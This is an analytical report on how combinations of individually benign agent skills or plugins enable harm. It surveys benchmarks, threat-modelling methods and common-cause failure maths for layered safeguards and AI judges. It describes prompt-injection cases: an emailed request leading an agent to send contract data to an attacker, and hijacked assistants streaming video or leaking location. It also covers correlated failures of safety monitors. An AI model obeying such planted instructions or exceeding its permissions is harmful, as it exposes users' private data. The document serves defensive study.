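| Installed skills | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the dropper pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill from the pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The dropper pair | 11 of 18 |

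Models complied most often with no skills installed, and the dangerous pair had no more effect than an unrelated one.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to be the opposite. Its SCR-CapFlow test has 150 cases in a simulated environment, each with one skill that can only find things and another that can act on them. The cases cover access permissions, reporting, device control, network settings and scheduled tasks.

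The researchers tested nine models under five conditions, with five trials per case. The agent had both skills in two of the conditions. In the neutral condition, the request described an ordinary task without telling the agent to link the skills harmfully. In the explicit condition, the request told the agent to find a target with one skill and act on it with the other. A trial counted as a successful attack only if skill B changed the target that skill A had found.

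| Condition | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0% | 0% |
| Skill A only | 0% | 0% |
| Skill B only | 1.4% | 0.7% to 1.7% |
| Both skills, neutral request | 33.6% | 0% to 91.5% |
| Both skills, explicit request | 35.9% | 0.7% to 92.5% |

Rates varied widely between models. With the neutral request, the rate was 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 75.5% for MiniMax-M2.7, 48.1% for GPT-5.5 and 30.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 4.4% for GPT-5.4, 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Opus 4.5. Without DeepSeek and MiniMax, the average would fall to about 19%. Both Claude models had slightly lower rates with the two skills than with skill B alone, so the paper's title does not describe every model tested.

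### Why the two results are compatible

The two experiments varied different things.

| | SkillReact's control | SCR-CapFlow |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The skills in the prompt, with the request held fixed | Which of two matching skills the agent had, and how the request was worded |
| The request | Openly asked for the harmful action | Described an ordinary task, or named the steps |
| What the skills added | Nothing the model needed to comply | The target and the means of acting on it |
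| What counted | A reply that went along with the request | A change to the target in a simulated environment |

In SkillReact's control, the request already contained everything the model needed. A model can write a download command without any skills, so installing skills could affect only its willingness to write one. The result shows that a dangerous pair did not make these models more likely to comply. It can't show whether an agent would connect two skills by itself, because the models had no tools to run and the request left no connection for them to make.

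SCR-CapFlow's scoring rule required a discovery by skill A and an action by skill B, so the near-zero rates for either skill alone are largely built into the test. The results show that some models nearly always use a link between skills when one is available, while others almost never do. The test doesn't measure how common such links are, because the researchers designed all 150 pairs to fit together.

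In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested different pairs of unmodified skills from public marketplaces while keeping the request harmless. When they chose pairs whose combined abilities covered a particular harm, the harm occurred in 17.0% of cases, compared with 7.1% for pairs chosen because their subjects resembled the harm and 3.1% for random pairs. So the choice of pair can matter a good deal when the request doesn't spell out the harm. The 17.0% is not an estimate for ordinary installations, because the researchers were looking for pairs that would produce the harm.

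In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 560 matched pairs and requests that helped the model connect the two skills. The average success rate was 27.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini, a much older model.

A model's refusal of an openly harmful request is also a poor guide to how it will treat a combination. Sonnet 4.6 refused every dropper request in SkillReact's rerun, but *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks through planted text succeeded against it 75.1% of the time. Models in those tests often stopped at obvious danger signs but were worse at noticing an attack that reached them through a chain of skills. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the attacks differed and Li and colleagues allowed two attempts at each.

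### A larger registry and a much smaller count

That study, published in October 2026, searched 13,598 skills that had passed ClawHub's security check. Its tool, KnotScryer, links two skills only when the agent can see what the first returns and supply what the second needs. It found 612 insecure combinations. Attacks on them succeeded in an average of 79.2% of tests across three agent frameworks and three models.

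The 13,598 skills form more than 92 million possible pairs, so KnotScryer's 612 combinations amount to about one per 150,000 pairs, compared with SkillReact's one in 25 (4%). The comparison is rough, partly because KnotScryer's combinations can contain more than two skills, but that doesn't come close to explaining the gap.

Some of the difference comes from the definitions. SkillReact's auditor checked whether harm was plausible, whereas KnotScryer requires evidence of a specific route from one skill to the other. KnotScryer also appears to miss many combinations. On a subset of 1,062 popular skills, it found 13, while a looser method that matches skills by risk labels proposed 829,462.

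The researchers attacked a random sample of 500 of those loose candidates and succeeded with 40.8% on the Hermes framework, 7.0% on OpenClaw and 1.6% on OpenCode. If the lowest rate held across all 829,462 candidates, there would be more than 13,000 working combinations. The 612 are therefore better understood as a list of strong cases than as an estimate of how many exist.

Whether skills count as "clean" also depends on the scanner. Cisco's scanner, which examines skills individually, rated every skill safe in only 84 of the 612 combinations. It flagged at least one skill in 522, but could not identify which pairing to avoid.

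In one of KnotScryer's cases, an agent had a skill that read the user's email and another that sent email to anyone. The user asked it to check her inbox and "handle what's needed". An attacker had emailed her a request for audit information, and the agent sent the attacker contract amounts and vendor names. The attacker in this demonstration knew which skills were installed and named the sending skill in the email, which a stranger might not be able to do.

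*CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers with less knowledge, who planted instructions in professional tasks without naming any skills. On OpenClaw, the overall success rate ranged from 12.1% with GPT-5.4 to 45.8% with DeepSeek-V4. In a separate test on another platform, the agent assembled the full chain in 63.2% of runs. After the removal of every skill flagged by a scanner that checks skills individually, the agent still did so in 31.6% to 40.8% of runs, depending on the scanner.

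In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) looked outside the marketplaces, examining 1,587 skills from 75 of the most popular GitHub repositories that contain skills. They confirmed two dangerous combinations. One could expose a login token, and the other joined a skill that retrieves old conversations with one that posts to Slack.

To test the Slack pair, Gandhi and colleagues hid an instruction in text that the agent had supposedly read during an earlier session. The user had approved shell commands in advance. GPT-5.2-Codex followed the hidden instruction in 2 of 12 runs, and GLM-5 in 7 of 12. Two dangerous combinations among roughly 1.26 million possible pairs is very few, but without a complete list of the real ones, nobody knows how many the scanner missed.

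Skills can also combine without passing data or a target to one another. In another part of their benchmark, Xie and colleagues offered five models harmful skills to install. The models accepted 1.1% of them on average, but 83.9% when a security-review skill had endorsed them first. A check that only adds up capabilities would not detect this effect.

### Cameras, locations and messages

SkillReact's eight capabilities suit an assistant that writes code or manages files. None covers a camera, a microphone, or a user's location or messages.

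This could make SkillReact fail to flag the pair that discloses a user's location on the phone assistant. It might record only outgoing network access for both a location plugin and a messaging plugin. Merging their lists would leave that single capability, which matches none of the ten forbidden combinations. One of Wang and colleagues' examples includes a skill that controls devices, but the analysis counts only its network access, regardless of whether the device is a lamp or a door lock.

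The other studies leave similar gaps:

- CompoSkill's seven capabilities include messaging, but not cameras or location.
- The permissions in *Scan Before You Install* cover files, shell commands, network access and the launching of further agents.
- *Runaway Reaction* tests eight harms from conventional computer security, such as stolen credentials and hidden back doors.
- SCR-CapFlow includes device control, but Xie and colleagues report results by model and not by type of case.
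- KnotScryer could in principle treat a location as private data, but Li and colleagues give no separate figures for it.

None of these six studies measures how often agent plugins pair a sensor with a way to send data out. The Android research covered location data, but only between apps, and the attacks on Gemini don't show how many users have a set of plugins that would allow such attacks.

The 4% estimate can't fill this gap. Camera and location plugins are probably rarer than skills that read files, which would lower the share of dangerous pairs. But a personal assistant nearly always has a way to send messages, so adding one location plugin could create a dangerous pair for many users.

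Extending SkillReact to sensors would be fairly simple at first, because its program needs only new text patterns and new forbidden combinations. The audit would be harder, because people rarely want their passwords sent to anyone but often want to share their location.

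## How do current threat-modelling methods treat these combinations?

A developer deciding which dangerous pairs of plugins to deal with first needs an estimate of how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, not just a count of the pairs. In the Gemini study, Nassi and colleagues make such an estimate for an assistant that can start a video call or open a window. They adapted their method, which they call a Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment (TARA), from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars.

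### Scoring the camera attack

The researchers gave each attack an impact level and a likelihood level, then looked up the resulting risk in a grid.

Impact has four parts: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Each part is scored from negligible to critical, and the highest score is the overall impact. For the invitation that made a phone stream video through Zoom, the financial and safety scores are negligible. The operational score is minor because the user can easily undo the action. The privacy score is critical because the attacker records the user in real time, so the overall impact is critical.

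Likelihood is the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The last column shows the researchers' scores after they added a set of defences.

| Factor | Camera attack | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (an AI specialist with a doctorate) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
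| Knowledge needed | 2 (the user's email address) | 0 (how the assistant and its defences work) |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 0 (up to a year) |
| User interaction | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |
| **Mean** | **2.5** | **1.17** |

The first set of scores adds up to 15, and 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5. Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". In the grid, a very likely attack with critical impact is a critical risk.

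Nassi and colleagues assigned these scores by judgement, without measuring how often the attacks work. They rated 13 of the 14 attacks "very likely", so the ranking depends almost entirely on impact. The exception is phishing, which scores 0 for user interaction because the victim has to type in her details. Its mean score is 2.17, which counts as "likely".

Averaging also lets easy steps make up for a very hard one. Suppose an attack scores 3 on five factors but 0 on knowledge, because it requires the assistant's confidential design. Its mean is 2.5, the same as the camera attack's, although hardly anyone could carry it out. The mean doesn't reflect that an attacker needs the equipment, the knowledge and the user's cooperation all at once.

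### How firm is the lower score?

For the second set of scores, the researchers assumed that the assistant has five of the defences the study recommends, including limits on chains of tool calls. They reasoned that bypassing all five would take expert skill, costly equipment and months of work. The scores now add up to 7, and 7 ÷ 6 is about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". The camera attack drops from a critical risk to a medium one.

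One extra point on any factor would undo much of that improvement. If preparation took less than a month, for instance, the total would be 8 and the mean 1.33, which is rated "moderately likely". The camera attack would then be a high risk, as would the five other attacks that the researchers moved down to medium.

Yair's follow-up attack gives some reason to doubt the assumption about preparation time. He reported it less than two months after Google said its defences held. Google's defences were not exactly the set that the study assessed, so the attack does not directly test the score.

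The study also gives all five classes of attack the same lower likelihood, although the defences protect against them unevenly. All five defences apply when a hijacked assistant launches another sub-agent or app. Only the limit on tool chains applies when it misuses the tools of the sub-agent that read the hostile text, yet both cases score 1.17.

### Checking the 73%

The study's own list of threats gives a slightly lower figure than its headline 73% for high to critical risks:

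| Risk before defences | Threats | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Video streaming, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm | 4 |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing | 2 |
| High | Abusive replies, the boiler, the lights, finding the user's location | 4 |
| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | 3 |
| Low | Disinformation | 1 |

Ten of these 14 threats, or 71%, are high or above. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers may have counted video streaming twice, since they list separate routes for it through the calendar and through email. That would make 11 of 15, or 73%.

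Opening the windows is rated "critical" only because of its privacy score, since someone could photograph the user through the open window. The risk of burglary gives it a safety score of "severe", which by itself would make it a very high risk.

### One invitation, several rows

Each outcome has its own row in the assessment, but a single hijacked session can cause several of them. In the researchers' tests, one link both revealed the phone's rough location and started a download. The study lists these as two threats, one rated high and the other medium.

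Listing the risks separately can make four critical risks look like four separate problems, when blocking one hostile invitation could prevent several of them. It can also understate the harm from one successful attack. An invitation that opened the windows, streamed video and stole emails would still have its impact rated "critical", because the scale has no higher level and the researchers take the maximum instead of adding harms together.

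Nassi and colleagues show the attacks' shared first step in a graph, and each row lists the steps that follow, such as launching a sub-agent and then an app. Their method can therefore describe a combination of abilities within one attack, but its risk scores don't account for different attacks sharing a first step.

### MAESTRO divides the system into layers

MAESTRO is a threat-modelling framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. It divides an agent system into seven layers: the model, its data, the agent software, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of plugins and other agents. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) applies MAESTRO to OpenClaw's code.

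Huang lists 39 threats, names the relevant part of the code for most of them, and suggests defences. He rates 11 as critical, including malicious plugins and hostile messages that trigger tools, but gives no formula for the ratings. None of the 39 specifically concerns a paired camera or a phone's location.

The layers help an analyst avoid overlooking part of the system, but most entries describe one weakness at a time. Huang adds one chain that crosses layers. An attacker gets in through an exposed gateway, reaches the stored conversations, and alters them to influence the model. The attacker then takes control of sub-agents and uses them to spread the attack to others. Huang calls this chain critical, even though one of its links, collusion between agents, has a "low" rating on its own. He doesn't explain how to find other chains or how to work out a chain's severity from its parts.

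OpenClaw's built-in security audit, which checks for unsafe settings, is among Huang's suggested defences for 24 of the 39 threats. He warns that part of this audit can fail silently and give false confidence, and he rates that threat as low. His defences for the chain come from five different layers, but they may not be separate barriers to an attacker, because one failed audit would weaken defences in every layer. A MAESTRO table has no place to record this shared dependence.

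### ATAG traces paths through a system

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for drawing attack graphs of multi-agent systems. An attack graph shows which conditions let an attacker take each step and what that step makes possible. ATAG extends MulVAL, an existing network security tool, and uses the same kind of rule as Spera's follow-up paper, so it can express combined risk directly.

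The analyst first describes which agents in the system receive input, how they connect, what tools they have and which model each one uses. Information about those models' known weaknesses comes from a database that the researchers built. It has 44 records covering 37 model versions, and includes published attack success rates where available.

In one case study, three agents plan a trip. The first extracts the destination from the user's request, the second researches it online and the third writes the itinerary. The request contains an instruction to favour a particular website, and hidden text on that site leads the third agent to send the traveller to a dangerous place. ATAG's rule for the second step applies only if someone has already compromised the first agent, the first and second agents are connected, and the second agent has internet access and a model with a suitable weakness.

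ATAG reproduced this attack and another against a system that answers email. The test is limited because Gandhi and colleagues wrote the rules for the same attacks they then tested the tool on.

ATAG scores each step in a path by multiplying the step's own score by the scores of all the conditions it needs. The final score is meant to show which paths are riskiest. Multiplying success rates is correct only if each step's rate accounts for what happened in earlier steps. But ATAG takes its rates from separate tests, and all three agents in the trip planner use the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so a weakness that lets an attacker past one agent may help with the next.

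The email case has a more definite problem. Its rule for a data leak requires a successful injection and two other results that both depend on it. Applying the scoring method through the graph multiplies the injection's score into the final product four times. If the injection had a 50% chance of success, those four factors alone would reduce the path's score to about 6%. Counting the injection twice might be reasonable, because the attacker sent one email to learn how the system worked and another to extract data, but counting it four times makes the leak look much less likely than it is.

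ATAG also scores individual agents, using the number of connections an agent has as a rough measure of impact. An agent with camera access and one connection could therefore score lower on impact than a text formatter with three connections.

### AgentCanary tests entry points and impacts

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks by how they enter an agent and what harm they cause. It lists five entry points and seven types of harm, which make 35 possible pairings. An entry point can lead to several harms, and different entry points can lead to the same harm.

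| Entry | What starts the problem | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | A malicious user gives the agent a harmful instruction | 46 |
| Outside content | A web page, email or other item contains hidden instructions | 181 |
| Skills and tools | A plugin contains malicious code | 110 |
| Memory and stored state | Saved information contains a harmful rule | 104 |
| Intrinsic failure | The agent mishandles an ordinary request without any attacker | 55 |

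The impacts are damage to the local system, data loss, contaminated memory, loss of system control, network attacks, business abuse and financial harm. AgentCanary has a separate category for failures without an attacker, which would include an agent giving out its owner's address while selling a keyboard. The Gemini assessment has no row for such a failure because it covers only deliberate attacks.

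Unlike the other three methods, AgentCanary measures what agents do. Li and colleagues ran its 496 tasks on 12 models, mainly in OpenClaw, with working tools inside isolated containers. The average rate of unsafe outcomes was 9% for hostile outside content, 42% for contaminated memory and 62% for malicious skills whose code was hidden in scripts. When there was no attacker, individual models produced unsafe outcomes in 20.0% to 61.8% of tasks. The researchers chose tasks that were ambiguous or hard to reverse, so these rates don't apply to everyday use.

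Claude Opus 4.6 judged all the results and was also the safest model tested. Li and colleagues chose it as the judge after a small internal trial in which its verdicts were the most stable and the closest to human verdicts. They don't report checking whether it favoured its own behaviour, so the model rankings should be read with some caution.

The tasks often involve combinations of abilities. In one, the user asks for a summary of an email about a holiday. The email contains hidden instructions to read bank credentials from a file, look up recent transactions and email them to an outsider. The attack uses access to email, files and a bank account, and the ability to send messages. AgentCanary's matrix records only the attack's entry point and intended impact, so it doesn't show which permission to remove.

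The researchers also tested 77 attacks that unfold over several sessions. An early step plants a harmful memory or skill, and a later request that looks harmless activates it. These attacks caused unsafe outcomes in 51% of cases on average, compared with about 35% for the basic set of direct instructions. The two sets contain different tasks, so the extra steps may not explain the whole difference. Still, adding a step can never raise a path's score in a method that multiplies success rates, while these results suggest that real attacks may not always follow that pattern.

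AgentCanary runs each long attack from beginning to end, so its results reflect any dependence between the steps without a separate calculation. But each task has one target impact and starts in a fresh container, so the results don't show how often one hijacked session would cause two kinds of damage.

They do suggest that the model is a shared cause of failure. GLM-4.7-Flash had the highest rate of unsafe outcomes for contaminated memory, long attacks and failures without an attacker, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest for all three. The surrounding software also matters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall safety score was 59.0 out of 100 in OpenClaw but 43.8 in another framework, Hermes. A database like ATAG's, which lists success rates by model, would not show that difference.

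### Adding a plugin or switching off an approval

A threat model for an assistant needs updating as the assistant's settings change, because a user can install a plugin or turn off confirmations in seconds. None of the four studies examined the phone assistant that texts the user's location to a meeting organiser, but each study's method can be applied to it.

| Method | How it would record the unwanted text | If the user adds the messaging plugin | If the user turns off confirmation |
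|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini TARA | A row for disclosing the location | An analyst adds rows for the new outcomes | An analyst assigns new likelihood scores |
| MAESTRO | Tool misuse through a hostile message | The threat is already listed as critical | A defence no longer works, but the rating stays the same |
| ATAG | A goal that requires location access, messaging and a missing safeguard | The new tool may complete a path | The missing safeguard may complete a path |
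| AgentCanary | Outside content leading to loss of data | Someone has to build and run new tasks | Someone has to run the tasks again |

ATAG is the easiest of these to update, because an analyst can add one fact about the assistant and regenerate the graph. It would find the new danger only if someone had already written a rule for disclosing a location, but the published rules cover misinformation and leaks by email. A developer could use rules like these to find which harmful outcomes a new plugin makes possible, then test each complete attack as AgentCanary does. That would avoid estimating a path's likelihood by multiplying scores for its steps.

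## How should a threat model count risks that share a cause?

Multiplying the probabilities of individual accidents gives their combined probability if the accidents are independent. Risks from an agent's plugins are not independent, because the same model controls them all. Anyone who hijacks the session can direct every plugin in it. In the Muse flaw, for example, one stolen token was enough to reach a camera, a phone's location and the user's chat history.

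Reliability engineers call this a common cause failure. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines it as two or more items failing within a specified time from a single shared cause, so that the system may no longer do its job. Nuclear engineers have long dealt with the problem, and *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1988) sets out a framework for it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says experience has shown that the potential for shared failures often makes a fault substantially more serious.

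### One hijack, two harms

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose an attacker hijacks a user's assistant with probability 0.02 in any given month. In a hijacked session, the assistant reads the user's location with probability 0.8 and sends a message with probability 0.7, and neither action affects the chance of the other. For now, assume that without a hijack it never does either unasked.

| Event in one month | Calculation | Probability |
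|---|---|---|
| Assistant reads the location | 0.02 × 0.8 | 0.016 |
| Assistant sends a message | 0.02 × 0.7 | 0.014 |
| Both, if the events were unrelated | 0.016 × 0.014 | 0.000224 |
| Both, with the shared hijack | 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.0112 |

The correct probability of both events occurring is fifty times higher than the product of their separate probabilities. A user would face both about once every seven years, while the product gives once every 370 years.

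The product is too small by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, because it counts the probability of a hijack twice, although one hijack is enough for both events. If the hijack probability were 0.002, the product would be 500 times too small. Better protection against hijacking therefore lowers the real risk but makes multiplying the two probabilities underestimate it by a larger factor.

Adding the probabilities causes the opposite error. The sum, 0.016 + 0.014, gives a 3% chance that at least one of the events happens in a month. The correct figure is 0.02 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.3), or 1.88%, because the shared cause makes the two events more likely to happen in the same month.

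The example treats the two actions as independent once a hijack has happened, though a real attacker who wants the location will probably do both or neither. If the individual probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.7, the chance of both actions in a hijacked session must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, which gives a monthly probability of 0.010 to 0.014. Assuming independence within a hijacked session therefore changes the answer by a quarter at most, while ignoring the shared hijack makes it wrong by a factor of fifty.

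### Safeguards that miss the same attacks

Treating safeguards as independent when their failures share a cause can make them look much stronger together than they are. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual argument for layered protection. One technique with a 1% chance of failure leaves a 1% risk, but several independent ones can reduce it to one in ten billion. At that failure rate, this would take five techniques. But if a tenth of each technique's failures came from one shared cause, that cause alone would defeat all five in about one in a thousand cases.

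The beta-factor model uses a single number, β, for the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, 1% of harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If β is 0.5, half of each check's misses come from the shared cause, so both checks miss the same 5% of actions. Each check also misses about 5% for reasons of its own, so about 5.25% (0.05 + 0.05²) get past both.

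| Checks, each missing 10% | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | about 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | about 5.00% |

A third check with the same shared cause adds almost nothing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the model to AI systems that review other AI systems. It shows that the joint miss rate can't fall below the part due to the shared cause, which is 5% here, however many reviewers share it. (Its version of the formula gives 5.26% for two checks, because a check can fail for its own reasons only when the shared cause hasn't already defeated it.) Replacing one of the two checks with an unrelated one of the same quality would lower the joint miss rate to 1%.

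Reviewers may share components such as the model family, training data, tools, filters and hosting. Safety rules written into an agent's prompt are an extreme case of this overlap. As *Parallax* (2026) points out, they run on the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate, so an injection that takes over the model can also override the rules.

Checks with no common components can still fail together, because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Using different suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee a low β.

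### What happens when researchers measure the overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap for checks on agents' actions, using 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a safe system should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. The others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Each one misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
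|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| The rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Fitting the beta-factor model to the two judges gives a β of about 0.46, close to the invented value of 0.5. By contrast, the rules and the judge missed about as many actions together as independent checks would have. But there were only seven joint misses, so the true rate of joint misses could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%, and Yang does not claim to have established independence.

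Judges from different companies were little better. When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model together gave as much protection as 1.26 independent checks of the same average quality. The rules plus one judge were equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09 such checks.

A check's accuracy on its own was also a poor predictor of how much it added to the set. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

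These tests don't show that a few text rules will halve an assistant's risk. All three collections of test actions came from the project that wrote the rules, and the project had tuned or patched the rules on two of them. On the third, which covered cloud services and similar systems, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions. On a set of commands from another team, every check missed most cases, and the rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. No attacker adapted to the checks in any of these tests, but someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

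Yang also could not determine why the judges failed together. Case difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess, depending on the method. A β of 0.46 therefore describes how often the judges fail together, but it does not identify a component that a developer could replace.

Referrals to a human also complicate the count. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review, and five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on whether a referral counted as a catch. For a phone assistant, a referral stops a message only if the user reads the referral and refuses.

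In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around two older open models. The attacks aimed to make the models answer harmful requests, not to misuse plugins. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the seven safeguards together let through more attacks than their individual results predicted.

A much smaller study found no such overlap. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read chemical hazard codes from web pages and vote on the answer. If the models had failed independently, the two weaker ones would have been expected to fail together in about three runs, but they never did. The failures came from only a few of the nine substances tested, so this is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that developers should measure the overlap between their own checks rather than use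 a β measured on someone else's.

### Bayesian networks

The hijack example has one cause and two effects. A real assistant has many more, and the agent may also make mistakes without an attacker. A Bayesian network can represent all of this as a diagram of events, with arrows that usually run from causes to effects. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events with arrows pointing to it.

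Suppose that in a month without a hijack, the assistant reads the location by mistake with probability 0.01 and sends an unrequested message with probability 0.01, independently. The probability of a location reading rises to 0.0258 and that of a message to 0.0238, but the probability of both barely changes, at 0.0113. That is about 18 times the product of the separate probabilities, compared with 50 times when hijacking was the only cause.

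The network can also be used to reason backwards from evidence. If the user finds a message she didn't ask for, the probability that someone hijacked the session that month rises from 2% to 59%, and the probability that the assistant also read her location rises from 2.6% to 47%. If the risks were listed separately, the message would give her no reason to worry about her location.

The tables can need a lot of data. An event with three possible causes, each present or absent, needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that the arrows are a strong assumption that analysts can find hard to check. If nobody draws the arrow from a hijack to the camera, for example, the network will treat the two as unrelated.

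Tunctürk and colleagues included a beta factor in their Bayesian network. The network's inputs were each model's test results, the rule for combining the models' answers and an assumed mix of easy and hard cases. They also allowed for failures in the voting step, so the whole system could not fail less often than that step. If voting failed in 5% of cases, three models would be no more reliable than the middle one alone, at least at the optimistic end of the range. In an assistant with several safeguards, the software that collects their results and blocks the action can fail in the same way.

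### Copulas

A copula describes how strongly events or quantities depend on each other, separately from how likely or large each one is. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, the share of attacks that both miss can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on the copula.

Copulas are most useful when an analyst knows that two risks move together but not why. An example might be the number of accounts an attacker reaches and the time before anyone notices. When the cause is known, as with a hijacked session, a Bayesian network is usually the more natural choice.

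Estimating a copula requires joint observations, such as the results of running both checks on the same actions. Separate test reports can't provide them. Touzet and colleagues warn that choosing the right copula can be difficult. The choice matters most for extreme events, which have the least data, because two copulas that fit ordinary data equally well can give different probabilities of the worst losses happening together.

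### How false precision arises

The nuclear industry has spent decades collecting evidence about failures that share a cause. According to the NRC, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search reports of equipment failures, record those with a common cause in a database and use them to estimate the figures that risk models need. Public reports about AI agents can't yet support such estimates because they rarely give the number of sessions.

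With so little data, a calculation can easily look more certain than it is. The 0.0112 in the hijack example has three significant figures, but all its inputs are invented. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give too much weight to numbers that look precise.

This can happen even with real data. In the chemical study, Tunctürk and colleagues made 270 calls but used only nine substances, submitting each one repeatedly. When they counted every usable call as separate evidence, they estimated that the voting system would fail in 3.6% to 6.2% of cases. When they counted by substance, the range widened to 4.8% to 40.7%. Testing an assistant by repeating a few hostile messages hundreds of times would have the same weakness.

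### An assessment procedure

The following procedure combines steps from these methods. It is a synthesis and not a published standard.

1. List the agent's capability set, including stored data, the other apps it can open and the actions it can take without approval.
2. Name the forbidden outcomes, specifically enough that two people would agree on whether one had happened.
3. Find the combinations of abilities that lead to each outcome, for instance by computing a closure.
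4. Mark the causes they share, such as a session, a model, a login token or an approval setting.
5. Estimate how likely each shared cause is, and then how likely each outcome is given that cause, using ranges.
6. Score the impact of outcomes that happen together as a case of its own.
7. Repeat the assessment after any new plugin or permission, and after any change to the model or the approval settings.

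Fault-tree analysis, an older method that traces a failure back to its causes, offers a way to decide what to address first. Touzet and colleagues suggest giving priority to the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the harm. These sets resemble Spera's minimal unsafe sets, but they can also include events such as a hijack or a missed warning.

An analyst can also treat too many risks as shared. The NRC cautions that uncertainties in modelling common causes can lead analysts to overestimate shared failure. For example, two plugins from one developer may share a flaw, but that alone doesn't mean one attack will defeat both.

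### An assistant with location, camera and messaging

Suppose an assistant can read the phone's location, take pictures, and read and send messages, all without approval. The user would forbid it from sending her location or a picture to anyone she hasn't chosen. Location and messaging access together make it possible to send her location to such a person, and camera and messaging access make it possible to send a picture.

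A hijacked session could cause both outcomes. They also share the messaging plugin, which lets hostile text in and private data out.

The hijack probability depends on how many hostile messages arrive and how often one works. If each message had a 0.2% chance of working, which is Anthropic's single-attempt figure for Claude Opus 5, one to ten hostile messages a month would give a monthly hijack probability of about 0.2% to 2%. Nobody knows how many hostile messages a typical user receives, and a weaker model or a more skilled attacker would raise the range.

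The remaining figures are illustrative. The low value for the chance of both outcomes applies if they are independent once a hijack has happened. The high value applies if every attacker who takes a picture also takes the location.

| Outcome | Probability, given a hijack | Probability in any month |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the location | 40% to 80% | 0.08% to 1.6% |
| Sends a picture | 20% to 50% | 0.04% to 1% |
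| Sends both | 8% to 50% | 0.016% to 1% |

Multiplying the highest monthly figures for the separate outcomes, 1.6% and 1%, gives 0.016%. That is the lowest figure in the range for both outcomes happening together, so multiplication understates the combined risk for anyone who accepts the high figures.

The two disclosures are also worse together. A stranger who has the user's location knows where she is, and a picture might show that she is alone. Suppose an analyst gives each disclosure alone 10 points for impact and the combination 50. The 50 replaces the two separate scores, which total 20, so the combination adds 30 points.

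The average impact of a hijack is then 10 times the probability of sending the location, plus 10 times the probability of sending a picture, plus 30 times the probability of sending both. This is 4 + 2 + 2.4, or 8.4 points, at the low end and 8 + 5 + 15, or 28 points, at the high end. Multiplying these totals by the hijack probability gives a monthly risk score between 0.017 and 0.56.

The highest score is 33 times the lowest, which is too wide a range for a safety certificate. The scores can still help the user decide whether to install the camera plugin. Without the camera, the average impact of a hijack is 4 to 8 points. For any consistent set of estimates within these ranges, adding the camera makes the risk between 1.9 and 5.3 times as high. The user doesn't need to know the hijack probability for this comparison, because it cancels out as long as the camera plugin doesn't itself make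 hijacks more likely.

The analyst can include approval in the calculation as another conditional probability, the chance that the user accepts a message she should have refused. If one message contains both the location and the picture, a single mistaken tap releases both, so the analyst should multiply by that chance once, not once for each disclosure.

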